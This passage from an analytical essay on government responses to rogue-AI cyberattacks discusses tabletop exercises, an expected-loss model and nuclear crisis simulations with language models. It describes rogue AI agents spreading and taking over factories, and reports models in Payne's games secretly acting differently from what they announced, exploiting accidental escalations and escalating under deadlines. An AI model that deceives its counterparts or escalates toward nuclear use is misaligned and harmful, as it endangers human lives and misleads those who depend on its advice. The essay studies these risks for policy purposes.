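In the first half, a huge cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading around the world, and have begun to take over factories.

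All four groups spent part of the first half discussing who was responsible and whether China was involved. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond firmly and try to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted quick help from China to lock down networks. The players thought these plans were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

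They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military networks and isolating suspect data centres. A simple example shows when such steps are the best choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's losses depend on its response and on who was behind the attack:

| A's response | Loss if B ordered the attack | Loss if an AI acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against B | 20 | 80 |
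| Ask B for help | 60 | 10 |
| Only protect its own networks | 40 | 30 |

If $p$ is the chance that B ordered the attack, the expected losses are

$$80 - 60p, \qquad 10 + 50p, \qquad 30 + 10p$$

for the three responses in turn. Asking B for help is best when $p$ is below 50%, and mobilising is best when it is above about 71%. In between, A should protect its networks and keep investigating. The leaders in the earlier crisis example, who were 71% sure that B was guilty, would be right on the line.

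This middle course works only if A can safely wait. The players said they would favour more aggressive responses if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming. In the table, that fear would make only protecting the networks a worse option, and so make mobilising more appealing.

The exercise is good evidence that experienced people would suspect a rival state before they knew the source of an attack. It's weaker evidence that they would cooperate with that state afterwards, because the organisers told the players that an AI was responsible. In a real crisis, leaders might never get an answer they trusted. The players also asked for a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China before any crisis began.

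European officials had similar trouble recognising what they faced. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France dealt with criminals who were using a powerful AI model for cyberattacks. The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and depended on the model's developer to tell them how dangerous the model was. Such delays make it harder to stop an AI that is still spreading, but they may help avoid a war, since ministers who have not agreed that there is a crisis are unlikely to order a missile strike.

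### Language models with nuclear weapons

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) presents the King's College London simulations that Singer discusses. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

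In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the program turned it into all-out war by accident.

Payne had built these accidents into the game by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The program told that model about the change but showed its opponent only the action, which put the model in roughly B's position after C attacks A. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to profit from their own. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "'madman' window" in which its opponent might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that one of its accidents might provide cover for a deliberate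 nuclear threat. A human government might be similarly tempted to keep quiet about a rogue AI because the attack made the government look tougher than it was.

The figure of 95% says little about human leaders, and part of it comes from repetition. In the second scenario of Schneider and colleagues' game, each team made one plan, and 9% of the teams used nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each time. If each player had a 9% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, independently of what had gone before, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

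$$1 - 0.91^{32} \approx 95\%$$

The comparison is rough, because the games were very different and the choices were not independent. There are better reasons to think the models were more aggressive than people. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), human experts and language models played the same game about a crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI-enabled American weapon had not performed as intended. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

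In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract simulations like Payne's offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. Keay ran hundreds of more detailed simulations in which an AI model drew on military doctrine and historical cases. The model tended to start using nuclear weapons when a country was about to lose a regional war, not when the country itself was collapsing, and their use usually stayed limited.

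Payne's results apply more directly to AI advisers. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one. A government could therefore test an adviser in calm conditions, find it cautious, and get very different advice in a crisis. Newer models may behave differently from the three in the study, but governments still need to test advisers under time pressure.

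An AI model's advice would affect the response only if leaders followed it. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"* that they may do so because language models imitate human reasoning so well. A leader who believes that a model has weighed the evidence and ethics of a decision may be readier to defer to it, and may also see deferring as a way to avoid responsibility. Singer doubts that a president would defer to a machine on a nuclear strike. A president seems more likely to accept a model's judgement that B was probably behind a cyberattack, which sounds like a technical question but could matter just as much.

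### An attacker that strikes again, and on both sides

Most of these cases and experiments involve one incident. A rogue AI might cause many, and how A responds to the fifth could depend on what it learned from the first four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a 5% chance of using force after the first incident. If that chance stays the same for each incident, A has about a 23% chance of using force at least once in five incidents. If A's leaders lose patience and the chance rises by five percentage points each time, the overall chance is about 56%. If they learn to recognise the AI's behaviour and the chance falls by one point each time, the overall chance is about 14%.

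India's experience fits the rising version better than the falling one, although its restraint after Mumbai does not. Australia's experience in 2026 may fit the falling version, because Australia already knew of a similar intrusion when it learned about the Medicare breach.

Militants have sometimes been a common enemy of India and Pakistan, as a rogue AI might be of A and B. In December 2003 Musharraf survived two assassination attempts in Rawalpindi, at least one of which involved a member of Jaish-e-Mohammed, a group that India had accused him of sheltering. Two weeks after the second attempt, India and Pakistan agreed to resume peace talks. Relations had already been improving, so the attacks don't fully explain the agreement, but they gave Musharraf a personal reason to see the militants as a danger.

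But B's losses may not convince A. In the first half of Smith and colleagues' exercise, the players knew that similar attacks were happening all over the world but still discussed whether China was behind them.
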